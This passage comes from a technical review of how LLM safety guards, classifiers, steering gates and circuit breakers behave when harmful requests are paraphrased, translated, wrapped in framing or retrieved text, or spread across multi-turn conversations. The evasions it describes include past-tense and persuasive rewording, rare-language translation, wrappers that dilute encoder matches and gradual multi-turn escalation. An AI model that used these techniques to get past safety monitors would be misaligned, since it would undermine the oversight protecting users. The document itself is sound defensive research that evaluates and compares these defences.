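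Pinneri and Louizos also fine-tuned the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. For $n$ paraphrases with safety scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

where $\hat{p}$ is a shared target. No human labels are involved, so everything depends on how the target is chosen.

The mean is a poor choice. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful answer score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.37, so two unusually high scores would teach the guard to treat the other three versions as much safer than it did before. In the experiments, training towards the mean gave very low flip rates partly because the guards drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. (A guard that always answers "safe" never flips.)

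The skew-aware target tries to ignore such outliers. It converts the scores to log-odds and compares the quartiles to see which way the distribution leans:

- If a few scores are unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.12 in the example.
- If a few are unusually low, the target is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the middle, at about the 40th percentile.

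In effect, the guard's verdict on most of the paraphrases becomes its training target. That helps when the guard is usually right, but if it wrongly accepts most versions of a harmful answer, the second rule trains it to accept the rest too. Because consistent verdicts can still be wrong, accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate set with human labels, is an important check. It rose by 1.6 percentage points on average (the paper's figure of about 2.5% is a relative gain), although both ShieldGemma models stayed below 50%.

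The abstract also reports a 58% reduction in variability, which matches the fall in the average of the three columns in the table above, from 36% to 15% across the six guards. That average is misleading because it can fall without any label changing. In another of the paper's experiments, temperature scaling lowered it from 30% to 1% for ShieldGemma 9B by moving answers between the three groups. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by the same constant, which moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it cannot change any labels.

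Splitting the answers only at the 0.5 threshold avoids this problem and gives a more modest result. The flip rate for answers originally labelled unsafe fell in all six guards, from an average of 68% to 45%, but the rate for answers originally labelled safe rose in five of the six. In Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate for safe answers rose from 0.54% to 1.59%. The percentages suggest that this group held about 2,000 answers, so the rise would mean about 21 more flips, which could outweigh the improvement in the much smaller unsafe group.

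Results on unfamiliar styles were mixed too. Pinneri and Louizos rewrote answers as mock Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which had appeared in training. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell in all six guards. Among confidently safe answers, flips fell in three guards and rose in the other three:

| Guard | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.5% | 10.0% |
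| Llama Guard 3 1B | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 11.5% | 10.2% |

Even the lowest of these rates is well above those for ordinary paraphrases, which were all under 1%. A strange style seems to make these guards more likely to flag harmless text, and training on ordinary paraphrases doesn't reliably fix that.

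### Rewording the request while the action stays fixed

Some guards judge actions instead of answers. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, for example to send an email or move money. An agent guard decides whether to allow each call before it runs. The guard receives the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, the text the tools returned, and the proposed call.

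In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) changed the user's instruction in recorded agent steps and kept everything else identical to the byte. They used 1,220 steps, 352 of them unsafe, from tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. The steps share 58 user instructions. Each instruction had six English rewordings (one with typos, one with different vocabulary, one terse, one long and polite, one casual and one paraphrased by a person) and translations into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. A placebo condition added a trailing space and removed double spaces.

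The checks on meaning were much stricter than in the earlier study. Each version had to keep all names, dates, amounts and quoted text, and two models from different companies compared it with the original. A person then read every English, German, French and Turkish version. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so the checks on those translations relied on the two models and on translation back into English.

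The study tested eighteen guards, plus a control described below. Most of the guards were prompted to judge whether the request was malicious, whether a third party was attacking and whether the action was harmful. Their answers were combined into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a score of at least 0.5 blocked the action.

The table shows selected guards. The placebo column gives the percentage of verdicts that changed after the trivial edit. The other columns give the average percentage that changed after rewording or translation, minus the placebo rate.

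| Guard | Placebo | Added by English rewording | Added by translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7 | 0.6 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Safiron 8B | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
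| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7.7 |

The last four are purpose-built agent guards, and the others are general models with a suitable prompt. Under English rewording, no general guard exceeded its placebo by more than 1.4 points on average. Individual rewordings had somewhat larger effects, with the long polite version adding 2.3 points in Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Among the purpose-built guards, the human paraphrase added 5.5 points in ShieldAgent.

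The placebo matters most for gpt-oss-120b. The human paraphrase changed 14.9% of its verdicts, but an extra space alone changed 12.7%. Subtracting the placebo rate can also make a guard look more stable than it is. TS-Guard ran once per step with no random sampling, so much of its 4.5% placebo rate may itself be sensitivity to form. The small adjusted figures mean that rewording changes verdicts only slightly more often than an extra space does, not that the verdicts are stable. English rewordings still changed about 6% of TS-Guard's verdicts on average.

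These flips had little consistent effect on errors. Only one combination of guard and English rewording significantly reduced the share of unsafe steps caught, by 1.3 points. The long polite version lowered false positives by 4.8 points in Nemotron 3 Nano 4B but raised them by 3.0 points in Qwen 3.5 9B, so politeness has no general effect that a developer could correct for.

Translation changed more verdicts, especially for small guards and less widely used languages. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, it added an average of 1.5 points in French, 3.1 in Turkish and 4.4 in Amharic. The largest change was in ShieldAgent, where Swahili altered 12.1% of verdicts, 10.5 points more than the placebo. Oddly, ShieldAgent made fewer errors as a result. It normally blocks 44% of harmless steps, but it blocked 5.3 points fewer when the request was in Swahili, while catching about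 as many unsafe ones. Nemotron Nano 9B's result was more worrying, because the share of unsafe steps it caught fell from 54% to about 47% in Amharic. Guards with 12 billion parameters or more never caught significantly fewer unsafe steps, but several blocked more harmless ones.

Block rates for some requests changed much more than the averages. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps that followed one request about hotels in Paris when the request was in English, and 92% of the same steps when it was in Turkish. With only 58 instructions, a few such cases can dominate a result. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because their analysis treats tasks that share an instruction as independent.

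Their explanation for the flips is tentative. In about 60% of steps, the agent's recorded history restates the user's request in English, so translating the request creates a mismatch. Before the experiment, they predicted that flips would be concentrated in the other 40%, where the guard's input contains the request only in translation. That was true of AgentDoG, but TS-Guard changed more verdicts where the history restated the request, perhaps because it treated the mismatch as a sign of risk. Translating the restatement as well would test this explanation directly.

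### Robust to the request, or indifferent to it

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard, catching 97.7% of unsafe steps and blocking 1.2% of safe ones. No rewording or translation affected it, because its verdicts did not depend on the user's request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request as a control, the model gave the same verdict on the original steps in all 3,660 comparisons (1,220 steps, three runs each).

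Changing the request won't affect a guard that doesn't use it. Ignoring the request may be sensible for these steps, because this benchmark hides its attacks in the text that tools return, and the agent's history usually shows what the user wanted. But the result is no evidence that Gemini would judge a request consistently if the request mattered. A more informative test would use actions that are safe only if the user asked for them, such as deleting a folder.

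The same point helps reconcile this study with Pinneri and Louizos, who found high flip rates when they reworded the text being judged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger instead reworded part of its context and left the evidence of harm unchanged. A guard could easily give stable verdicts when the context is reworded but not when the judged text is.

The two papers also count differently. Suppose that 2% of the answers in the earlier experiment scored as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 8B flipped on 59% of the answers that it labelled unsafe and 0.54% of those that it labelled safe, so the share of all answers with at least one flip would be

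$$0.02 \times 59\% + 0.98 \times 0.54\% \approx 1.7\%$$

The rate for a single paraphrase would be even lower. Llama Guard looks more stable than TS-Guard by this measure, even though its headline figure is many times worse. The earlier study also had no placebo, so nobody knows how many of its flips an extra space would have caused. Newer and larger guards may also have improved, but the two results can be consistent even if they haven't.

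### Text added around unchanged content

Adding text can change verdicts more than rewording does. *Style Over Substance* (2026) kept a model's replies fixed and put different framing around them. With an educational framing, Llama Guard 4 changed 34 verdicts from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. A moralising ending moved 16 verdicts to unsafe and none to safe. An average flip rate would not show whether a framing made the guard more lenient or stricter.

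Ordinary documents can have a similar effect. Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's prompt. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models.

When the guards judged requests, the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average. Of those changes, 72% were from right to wrong, and the share of harmful requests that the guards missed rose by about 7 points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and nine tenths of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guards judged a model's answers, adding the passages to the request changed 8.4% of verdicts. She et al. checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were new errors.

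The experiment had no placebo, and one of the guards was gpt-oss-120b, which was very sensitive to an extra space in the agent study, so some of the flips may be noise. But noise should produce about as many corrections as new errors, leaving the miss rate roughly unchanged. About 14% of the verdicts on harmless requests with alarming wording also changed, and two thirds of those changes were corrections, which again suggests a real shift. Harmless passages apparently push the guards towards "safe", which corrects some verdicts on harmless requests but also makes the guards miss more harmful ones.

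One passage caused most of the flips, and increasing the number to ten added few more, so length alone doesn't explain the shift. By contrast, probes with mean pooling missed more attacks as prompts got longer, because the extra text diluted the attack. Relevance mattered only somewhat, since random passages also changed verdicts, and in Llama Guard 4 they changed more verdicts than relevant passages did.

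Two simple remedies helped little. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason at greater length reduced flips by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. A prompt telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests were new errors.

Small classifiers can fail when inputs get much longer. In *Overflip*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that five of nine lightweight guards changed some verdicts from malicious to benign as inputs grew to thousands of tokens. Developers often train such guards on inputs of around 512 tokens, so good results at that length are weak evidence that a guard will work in a long conversation.

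### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented guards built for a deployed system, and their training data includes varied rewordings. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had a language model without refusal training use this list to write harmful and harmless requests and answers to them. They then used software to produce many versions of each example by paraphrasing it, translating it, changing the system prompt, applying known jailbreaks, or combining these changes.

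They trained two guards on this data. The input guard classifies the prompt by generating a label as the next token. After every token of the answer, the output guard generates a new score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

Unlike the consistency training described earlier, this approach gives every paraphrase the label of its original example. A paraphrase that the guard misclassifies therefore counts as an error in training, even if the guard misclassifies most other versions too. The drawback is that if a paraphrase changes the meaning so much that the original label no longer applies, the guard is trained on a wrong label.

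Training on more kinds of transformation generally improved detection at a fixed false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues then tested a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used transformations missing from the training data. They kept only attempts that drew a harmful answer from a model without safeguards, so that blocking gibberish would not inflate the results. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone, and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

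This is good evidence that the guards generalise to new forms, but it covers little variety in meaning, because all the attempts were built from ten questions about chemical weapons. The 95% figure also combines every kind of transformation, so it doesn't show how well the system handles a plain paraphrase.

About 183 active human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype, trying to get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. None of their reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no public service could tolerate. A low success rate against such a strict guard is weaker evidence that the guard responds to meaning.

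The most successful reports mainly used two strategies, rewording questions in innocuous terms and eliciting very long answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that both mostly exploited the grading, which gave points for relevant technical content even if the answer was of little practical use. That is plausible, since a question softened enough to pass the guard may no longer ask for anything dangerous. But if it still yields dangerous detail, the guard has failed, and a score based on matching expected content cannot always distinguish the two cases.

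Further testing showed that the output guard was vulnerable because it never saw the prompt, and some attacks produced answers that looked harmless without it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the separate guards with one that reads the answer together with the conversation, again trained on varied synthetic data. Context can therefore help a guard detect harm, although added documents misled the guards that She and colleagues tested.

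The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that answered more than five of eight dangerous questions in substantial detail.

| Version | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One guard reading the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
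| Small guard, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard (production version) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates are impressively low. The evidence of greater robustness is weaker because it rests on small counts of serious vulnerabilities. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers, payments and underlying Claude models also differed between versions.

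In the final round, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, no tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions. The version with a small guard followed by a larger one had passed the same test, but experts working outside the bounty programme later found universal attacks against it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* therefore says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

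## Defences designed to respond to meaning rather than wording

Anthropic's classifiers handle new wording partly because their developers trained them on many versions of each request. Other researchers try to make the mechanism itself less sensitive to wording. Their methods include gates that activate an intervention based on the topic, training that disrupts harmful activations, and procedures that judge several rewrites of the same input.

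### Gated interventions

A gated intervention adds a steering vector only when a detector's score $s(x)$ for the input reaches a threshold:

$$h' = h + g(x)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & s(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 & s(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

This spares harmless prompts. But when the gate misses a harmful one, $g(x)$ is 0 and $h' = h$, so the user gets the unprotected model. The share of harmful requests that the system blocks is

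$$P(\text{blocked}) = f\,b_1 + (1 - f)\,b_0$$

where $f$ is how often the gate fires, $b_1$ is the share blocked when it does, and $b_0$ is the share of missed requests that the model refuses without help. With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.5, the system blocks 96%. If a rewording lowers $f$ to 0.6 and $b_0$ to 0.2, the system blocks only 67%, even though the steering vector works as well as before. Both numbers may well fall together, since wording that hides harm from a detector may also hide it from the model.

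The best-known example is Conditional Activation Steering (CAST). As *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes it, CAST adds a behaviour vector only when the cosine similarity between the activation and a separate condition vector exceeds a threshold. *PatchBench* (2026) computes the condition vector from all the tokens in pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, which avoids the weakness of gates that read only the last token. It then picks the gate settings with the best $F_1$ score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) on validation prompts. If those prompts share the style of the training pairs, this procedure can select a gate that works only for that style. *The Safety Operator* also notes that results for such methods measure the accuracy of an external switch.

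Published tests of conditional steering on held-out forms seem to be rare. One of the most informative concerns unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* used models fine-tuned on questions and answers about fictional authors, and tried to suppress what they had learned about a few of those authors. Its method works in four steps:

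1. A small sentence encoder $\phi$, separate from the model, turns each text to be forgotten into a vector. Software groups these vectors into clusters with centres $c_1, c_2, \dots$
2. For each cluster, the researchers average the model's activations at one layer and store the result as a direction.
3. The encoder also processes each new query $x$. The gate fires for every cluster with $\text{sim}(c_j, \phi(x)) \ge 0.55$.
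4. If any cluster matches, the method averages the matching directions, removes the part shared with text the model should remember, and pushes the activation away from what is left. It then restores the activation's original length.

On Llama 3.2 1B, original and paraphrased queries gave identical results at every steering strength. This is slightly surprising, because even an unsteered model usually responds a little differently to a reworded question. The test was also small, since the forgotten set was 1% of the data, or about 40 questions.

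Paraphrasing did matter when the researchers built the directions. As mentioned earlier, directions built from a paraphrased corpus were weaker, and they were equally weak for original and paraphrased queries. The gate and the directions depend on wording differently because the gate uses an encoder trained to ignore wording, while the directions come from the activations of a model that had learned the original sentences.

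### Why paraphrase embeddings help, and where they stop

Developers train sentence encoders on pairs of related texts, moving the vectors of each pair closer together and those of unrelated texts apart. After enough training, "How do I end my lease early?" and "What's the way out of a rental contract?" get similar vectors although they share almost no words. A gate that compares vectors with a fixed centre will therefore usually treat both questions the same way.

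Training makes an encoder insensitive to the kinds of variation in its training pairs but does not guarantee insensitivity to other kinds, so the unlearning paper's description of its gate as invariant to paraphrase by construction is too strong. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically for language models trained on trick questions. Insensitivity to surface form carries over to a new wrapper to the extent that the wrapper shifts the representation in directions that training covered. If there is little overlap, the model may still handle the wrapper, but training does not guarantee it.

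Several changes to a request could fall outside an encoder's training. An encoder trained mostly on English may place a translation far from the original. A cipher leaves it little to recognise. A description that never names its subject may not match any cluster, and if a request is split across several messages, each message on its own may also fail to match.

Wrappers can weaken a match even when they keep the request word for word, because the added text also affects the prompt's vector. Suppose a question has a similarity of 0.7 with the nearest centre, and the wrapper's vector is perpendicular to those of the question and the centre. If the encoder gives the question and wrapper equal weight, the similarity of the whole prompt is $0.7/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.49, which is below the threshold of 0.55.

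The unlearning study measured this effect on a larger forgotten set. Its gate fired on 86% of plain questions about the forgotten authors, 74% of the same questions inside seven kinds of wrapper, and only 1% of unrelated inputs. With the gate active, the overlap between the model's answers to wrapped questions and the forgotten answers fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 means that an answer contains all of the forgotten answer's content. This average probably mixes two very different groups. If the 26% of wrapped questions that the gate missed kept an overlap of about 0.63, the others must have averaged about 0.28.

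The gate may not respond to meaning in any deep sense. When the researchers replaced the encoder with BM25, a standard search method that counts matching words, the results were just as good. They conclude that the gate mainly identifies topics. A paraphrased question about an author still contains the author's name, so matching names and topic words may be enough.

Topic is often the wrong criterion for a safety gate. A question about which household cleaners not to mix has much the same topic as a request for help making toxic gas from them. An encoder that places texts on the same topic close together, however they are worded, would tend to put both near the same centre, so the gate would fire on both or neither. The encoder would need to be trained to separate such pairs as well as to group paraphrases together.

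### Gates that act gradually or try again

A developer can also reduce the damage from a missed detection. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no gate with a continuous one, so steering gets stronger as unwanted content is detected more clearly. If a rewording lowered a detector's score from 0.60 to 0.50, a hard gate with a threshold of 0.55 would stop steering entirely, while steering proportional to the score would weaken by only a sixth. In the paper's experiments, the method produced less toxic text and preserved the model's abilities better than CAST or AlphaSteer.

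*GAPS* (2026) rechecks its gate at every token the model writes, so if the gate misses a disguised request, it may still detect the unwanted behaviour in the answer. It also steers each coordinate of the activation separately, and only if that coordinate's current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour than under the wanted one. Neither mechanism helps if the gate's score stays low throughout.

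In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) train classifiers to detect jailbreaks from patterns in each layer's activations, then skip the layers where a prompt looks most like a jailbreak. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal training had been removed, so that the model's own refusals would not inflate the result. The method blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. They suggest adding more types of attack to improve coverage, which implies that coverage depends on the types used in training.

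### Circuit breakers

Many different requests can lead to the same harmful answer, so a defence that acts on the model's activations while it produces the answer might not need to recognise every request. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tuned models so that harmful processing breaks down, often producing incoherent text.

The training uses two sets of examples. One contains harmful text, including harmful answers without the requests that led to them. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse, examples of refusal. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activation and $h'(x)$ that of the model in training. For harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

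$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\bigl(0,\; \cos(h(x_s),\, h'(x_s))\bigr)$$

It falls to zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. For text $x_r$ whose processing should stay the same, the retain loss is the distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two terms, with all the weight on rerouting at first and equal weights by the end.

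*BarrierSteer* (2026) notes that circuit breakers change the model before deployment, through an adapter (a small set of added weights), and compute no separate correction while it generates text. They are therefore not strictly an inference-time intervention. But their protection works through activations at run time, so, as with steering, the question is whether harmful text in a different wording or format still produces the activations that the model was trained to redirect.

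Four relevant evaluations used Llama 3 8B. Zou and colleagues tested requests in other languages and requests that a program repeatedly reworded when they failed. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested past-tense and persuasive versions of requests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) and *D-Judge* (2026) tested conversations that gradually approach a harmful subject. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced harmful answers.

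| Form | Tested by | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Zou and colleagues | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Other languages | Zou and colleagues | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Repeated automatic rewording | Zou and colleagues | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Past tense | Wang and colleagues | 21 | 2 |
| Persuasive rephrasing | Wang and colleagues | 32 | 4 |
| Conversations, five attack types | *D-Judge* | – | 17.0 |
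| Conversations, one attack type | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Slightly higher | 54.2 |

The past-tense result is good evidence of generalisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, introduced that test a month after the circuit breaker paper, so tense was a held-out form. They had found that putting a request in the past tense, with up to 20 attempts, raised harmful answers from 0% to 27% in Llama 3 8B and from 1% to 88% in GPT-4o. Future-tense versions had less effect, at 11% and 61%. (A past-tense question can pass for a historical one, so the change is not purely one of form.)

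Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests cut harmful answers from 74% to 0% when such refusals made up 5% of the training data, but it raised refusals of borderline harmless requests from 3% to 22%. Circuit breakers also raised refusals of ordinary user prompts in Llama, from 2.2% to 6.2%.

The rates for tense and persuasion come from one answer per prompt, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a user tries twenty versions. They also come from few prompts. Wang and colleagues report only even percentages for persuasion, which suggests a set of about 50 prompts. With a set that size, 4% would be two harmful answers.

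Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with a gate, in which a probe read the activation at every token of the answer and stopped the model if any token looked harmful. They set the probe's threshold so that it refused 6.2% of ordinary prompts, the same rate as circuit breakers. Across five single-turn conditions, unprotected Llama gave harmful answers to an average of 32.6% of attempts. A linear probe reduced this to 9.0%, a small neural network probe to 6.8%, and circuit breakers to 3.1%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from monitoring the answer as it develops, although none of the attacks tried to evade the probes.

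How well circuit breakers work also depends on the type of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained them on one category of harm and tested them on another, the defence worked better the more similar the categories were. Circuit breakers may therefore block reworded requests involving a harm covered in training but miss plainly worded requests involving a harm that was not.

### Longer conversations

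Conversations are clearly harder to defend than single requests, but how much harder is uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated attacks on each of ten harmful objectives, with up to ten turns and ten chances to backtrack and retry. *D-Judge* reports 18.9% for the same type of attack, about a third of their 54.2%. The two studies used different objectives and scoring, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automatic scorer did not always match their own definition of success. They therefore carried out five successful attacks by hand for closer study.

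In these five conversations, the researchers kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many earlier turns the model saw before it. A classifier trained on single-turn examples, which was 99.9% accurate on held-out ones, labelled each token of the answer as harmful or benign. As they added turns, the share of tokens labelled harmful tended to fall, usually dropping sharply when they included the second-to-last turn.

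This challenges Zou and colleagues' main argument for circuit breakers, which is that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicits it. Here the representation changed with the preceding conversation even though the output was identical word for word. Training that redirects the activations of harmful text in one context may therefore not redirect them in another.

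The number of turns may matter less than what they contain. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message, the classifier's results were nearly the same. However, the classifier was trained only on single-turn examples, so part of the drop may come from it failing on long inputs. Testing it on harmful answers that follow equally long but unrelated conversations would help to check this.

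Related training methods have since done better, but they still do not stop every attack. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports that one such method, X-Boundary, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers from 62.1% to 18.1%.

### Bringing harmful activations together

The rerouting loss pushes each harmful activation away from its old position without specifying where it should go, so a translated request and its original could end up in different places. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, replace it with a triplet loss, which compares two distances. For a harmful example $i$, with $\bar{h}'$ the average new activation of the harmful examples in the same batch,

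$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(h'_i, \bar{h}') - d(h'_i, h_i) + m\bigr)$$

The loss reaches zero once the new activation is closer to the harmful average than to its old position by at least the margin $m$. This gathers harmful examples into one region. A matching term keeps benign activations near their old positions and away from that region.

To measure whether the defence carries over to new forms, Simko and colleagues randomised the capitalisation of 159 harmful prompts with answers and translated them into five languages. They measured how far the defence moved each version's activation and divided that by how far it moved the original's. They then averaged the smallest ratio for each prompt. A value of 1 means that the defence moves even the worst version as far as the original, and a value near 0 means that it hardly moves at least one version of a typical prompt.

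Circuit breakers scored 0.63 with ordinary distance and 0.49 with cosine distance. The triplet method scored 0.80 and 0.66, and training it on deliberately difficult examples raised its cosine score to 0.70. The triplet method therefore generalises better, but its effect still shrinks in the least favourable form.

This score does not directly measure refusals. A defence that shifted every version by the same tiny amount would score a perfect 1 while giving no protection. A shift 63% as large as the original may still be enough to disrupt a harmful answer, and the low rate of harmful answers in other languages in the table above suggests that it often is.

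### Rewriting the input and voting

A developer can change a prompt's form several times and combine the verdicts, instead of making one detector insensitive to form. For example, the developer might generate ten paraphrases with a language model and run a guard on each. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and follows the majority. Erase-and-check deletes tokens and flags the prompt if a safety filter flags any version.

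Suppose a guard flags each rewrite of a harmful request with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the system blocks the request if at least six of ten rewrites are flagged. The probability of blocking it is

$$P(\text{blocked}) = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

The table gives the result for several values of $p$, along with the result when three flags are enough.

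| Chance of a flag per rewrite | At least six flags | At least three flags |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (harmful, fairly obvious) | 85% | 99.8% |
| 40% (harmful, well disguised) | 17% | 83% |
| 20% (harmless, alarming words) | 0.6% | 32% |
| 5% (harmless, ordinary) | Almost 0% | 1% |

Majority voting amplifies whatever the guard already tends to do. It raises a 70% chance of catching a harmful request to 85%, but lowers a 40% chance to 17%, so the guard gets worse at catching the requests it usually misses. Requiring only three flags solves this, but it also blocks a third of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

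Independence is also a generous assumption. All ten rewrites come from the same request, often through the same rewriting model, and go to the same guard. If the average correlation between verdicts is $\rho$, then $n$ verdicts reduce random error only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten verdicts and $\rho = 0.5$, that is 1.8.

Correlation can make voting worse than a single verdict. Suppose the guard always flags rewrites of half the harmful requests, and flags rewrites of the other half 40% of the time. A single verdict catches 70% on average. The six-flag rule catches all of the first half and 17% of the second, or 58% overall. Using different rewriting models, languages or guards should lower the correlation, while ten near-copies from one model add little except computation. Zou and colleagues list heavy computation as a drawback of both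 SmoothLLM and erase-and-check. Consistency training is meant to give a similar benefit from a single verdict.

Rewriting can help a guard by turning an unusual request into a form the guard can recognise, but it can also change the request's meaning. A rewriting model may drop the detail that makes a request dangerous, soften it, or refuse to repeat it. If several rewrites lose the harmful part, the guard can classify each one correctly and the vote will still be wrong about the original. A rewrite may also remove the purpose or context that made an alarming request acceptable, which can lead the guard to block a harmless user. Keeping the original among the inputs and checking the rewrites for lost content reduces these risks.

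Random character changes can break an attack that depends on an exact string, but they also act like typos, which turned some of Llama's refusals into answers in the tests by David and colleagues. A defence that runs the model on damaged copies of the prompt could therefore weaken the model's own refusals.

A system can also rewrite its output. *D-Judge* rewords the model's answers without changing their meaning, to mislead the automatic judge that an attacking program uses to plan its next message. Adding D-Judge to circuit breakers lowered the average success rate of the five multi-turn attacks from 17.0% to 3.0%. The gain comes from disrupting the program's search, so the method may not help against a human attacker who judges the answers directly.

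### What a smoothing guarantee covers

Some methods of this kind come with a mathematical guarantee that no change within stated limits can alter the verdict. Suppose a defence shows the guard ten randomly chosen words from a 40-word prompt, repeats this many times and follows the majority. If someone replaces $r$ words, the probability that a random selection contains none of them is

$$\Delta = \binom{40-r}{10} \bigg/ \binom{40}{10}$$

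The guard receives the same words as before in those selections, so the share it flags can fall by at most $1 - \Delta$. With two replaced words, $\Delta$ is 0.56. If the guard flagged 95% of selections from the original prompt, it must still flag at least 51%, and the majority verdict holds. With three replaced words, $\Delta$ is 0.41 and the bound drops to 36%, so the guarantee no longer applies, though the defence might still work.

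Full paraphrase and translation replace or move nearly every word, so both fall far outside such a limit. Erase-and-check has a different limit because its guarantee covers only added tokens. If someone appends no more tokens than the procedure deletes, one of the shortened versions is the plain request, so the prompt is caught as long as the filter flags that request. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests. Protecting against tokens inserted anywhere also requires a lot of computation, because there are 20,875 ways to delete one to three tokens from a 50-token prompt.

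A guarantee that a defence's verdict will not change when someone replaces two words does not depend on what those words mean. XSTest includes pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that differ by as little as a word or two. A defence with this guarantee must give both prompts in such a pair the same verdict, so it misclassifies one of them.

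## How to test whether an intervention survives a change of form

A smoothing guarantee covers a few replaced or added words. Evidence that an intervention survives paraphrase, a new format or another language has to come from experiments, and many of the experiments in earlier sections lacked a control that would have made their results unambiguous. The protocol below includes those controls and applies to steering vectors, probes and guards.

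### Freezing the settings

Before testing, a team should fix every tunable setting, including the vector, layer and strength of a steering intervention and the threshold of a detector. Otherwise it may pick the settings that happen to suit the test prompts. Suppose 20 settings would each block 80% of harmful requests in the long run, and the team tries them all on 100 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% by luck.

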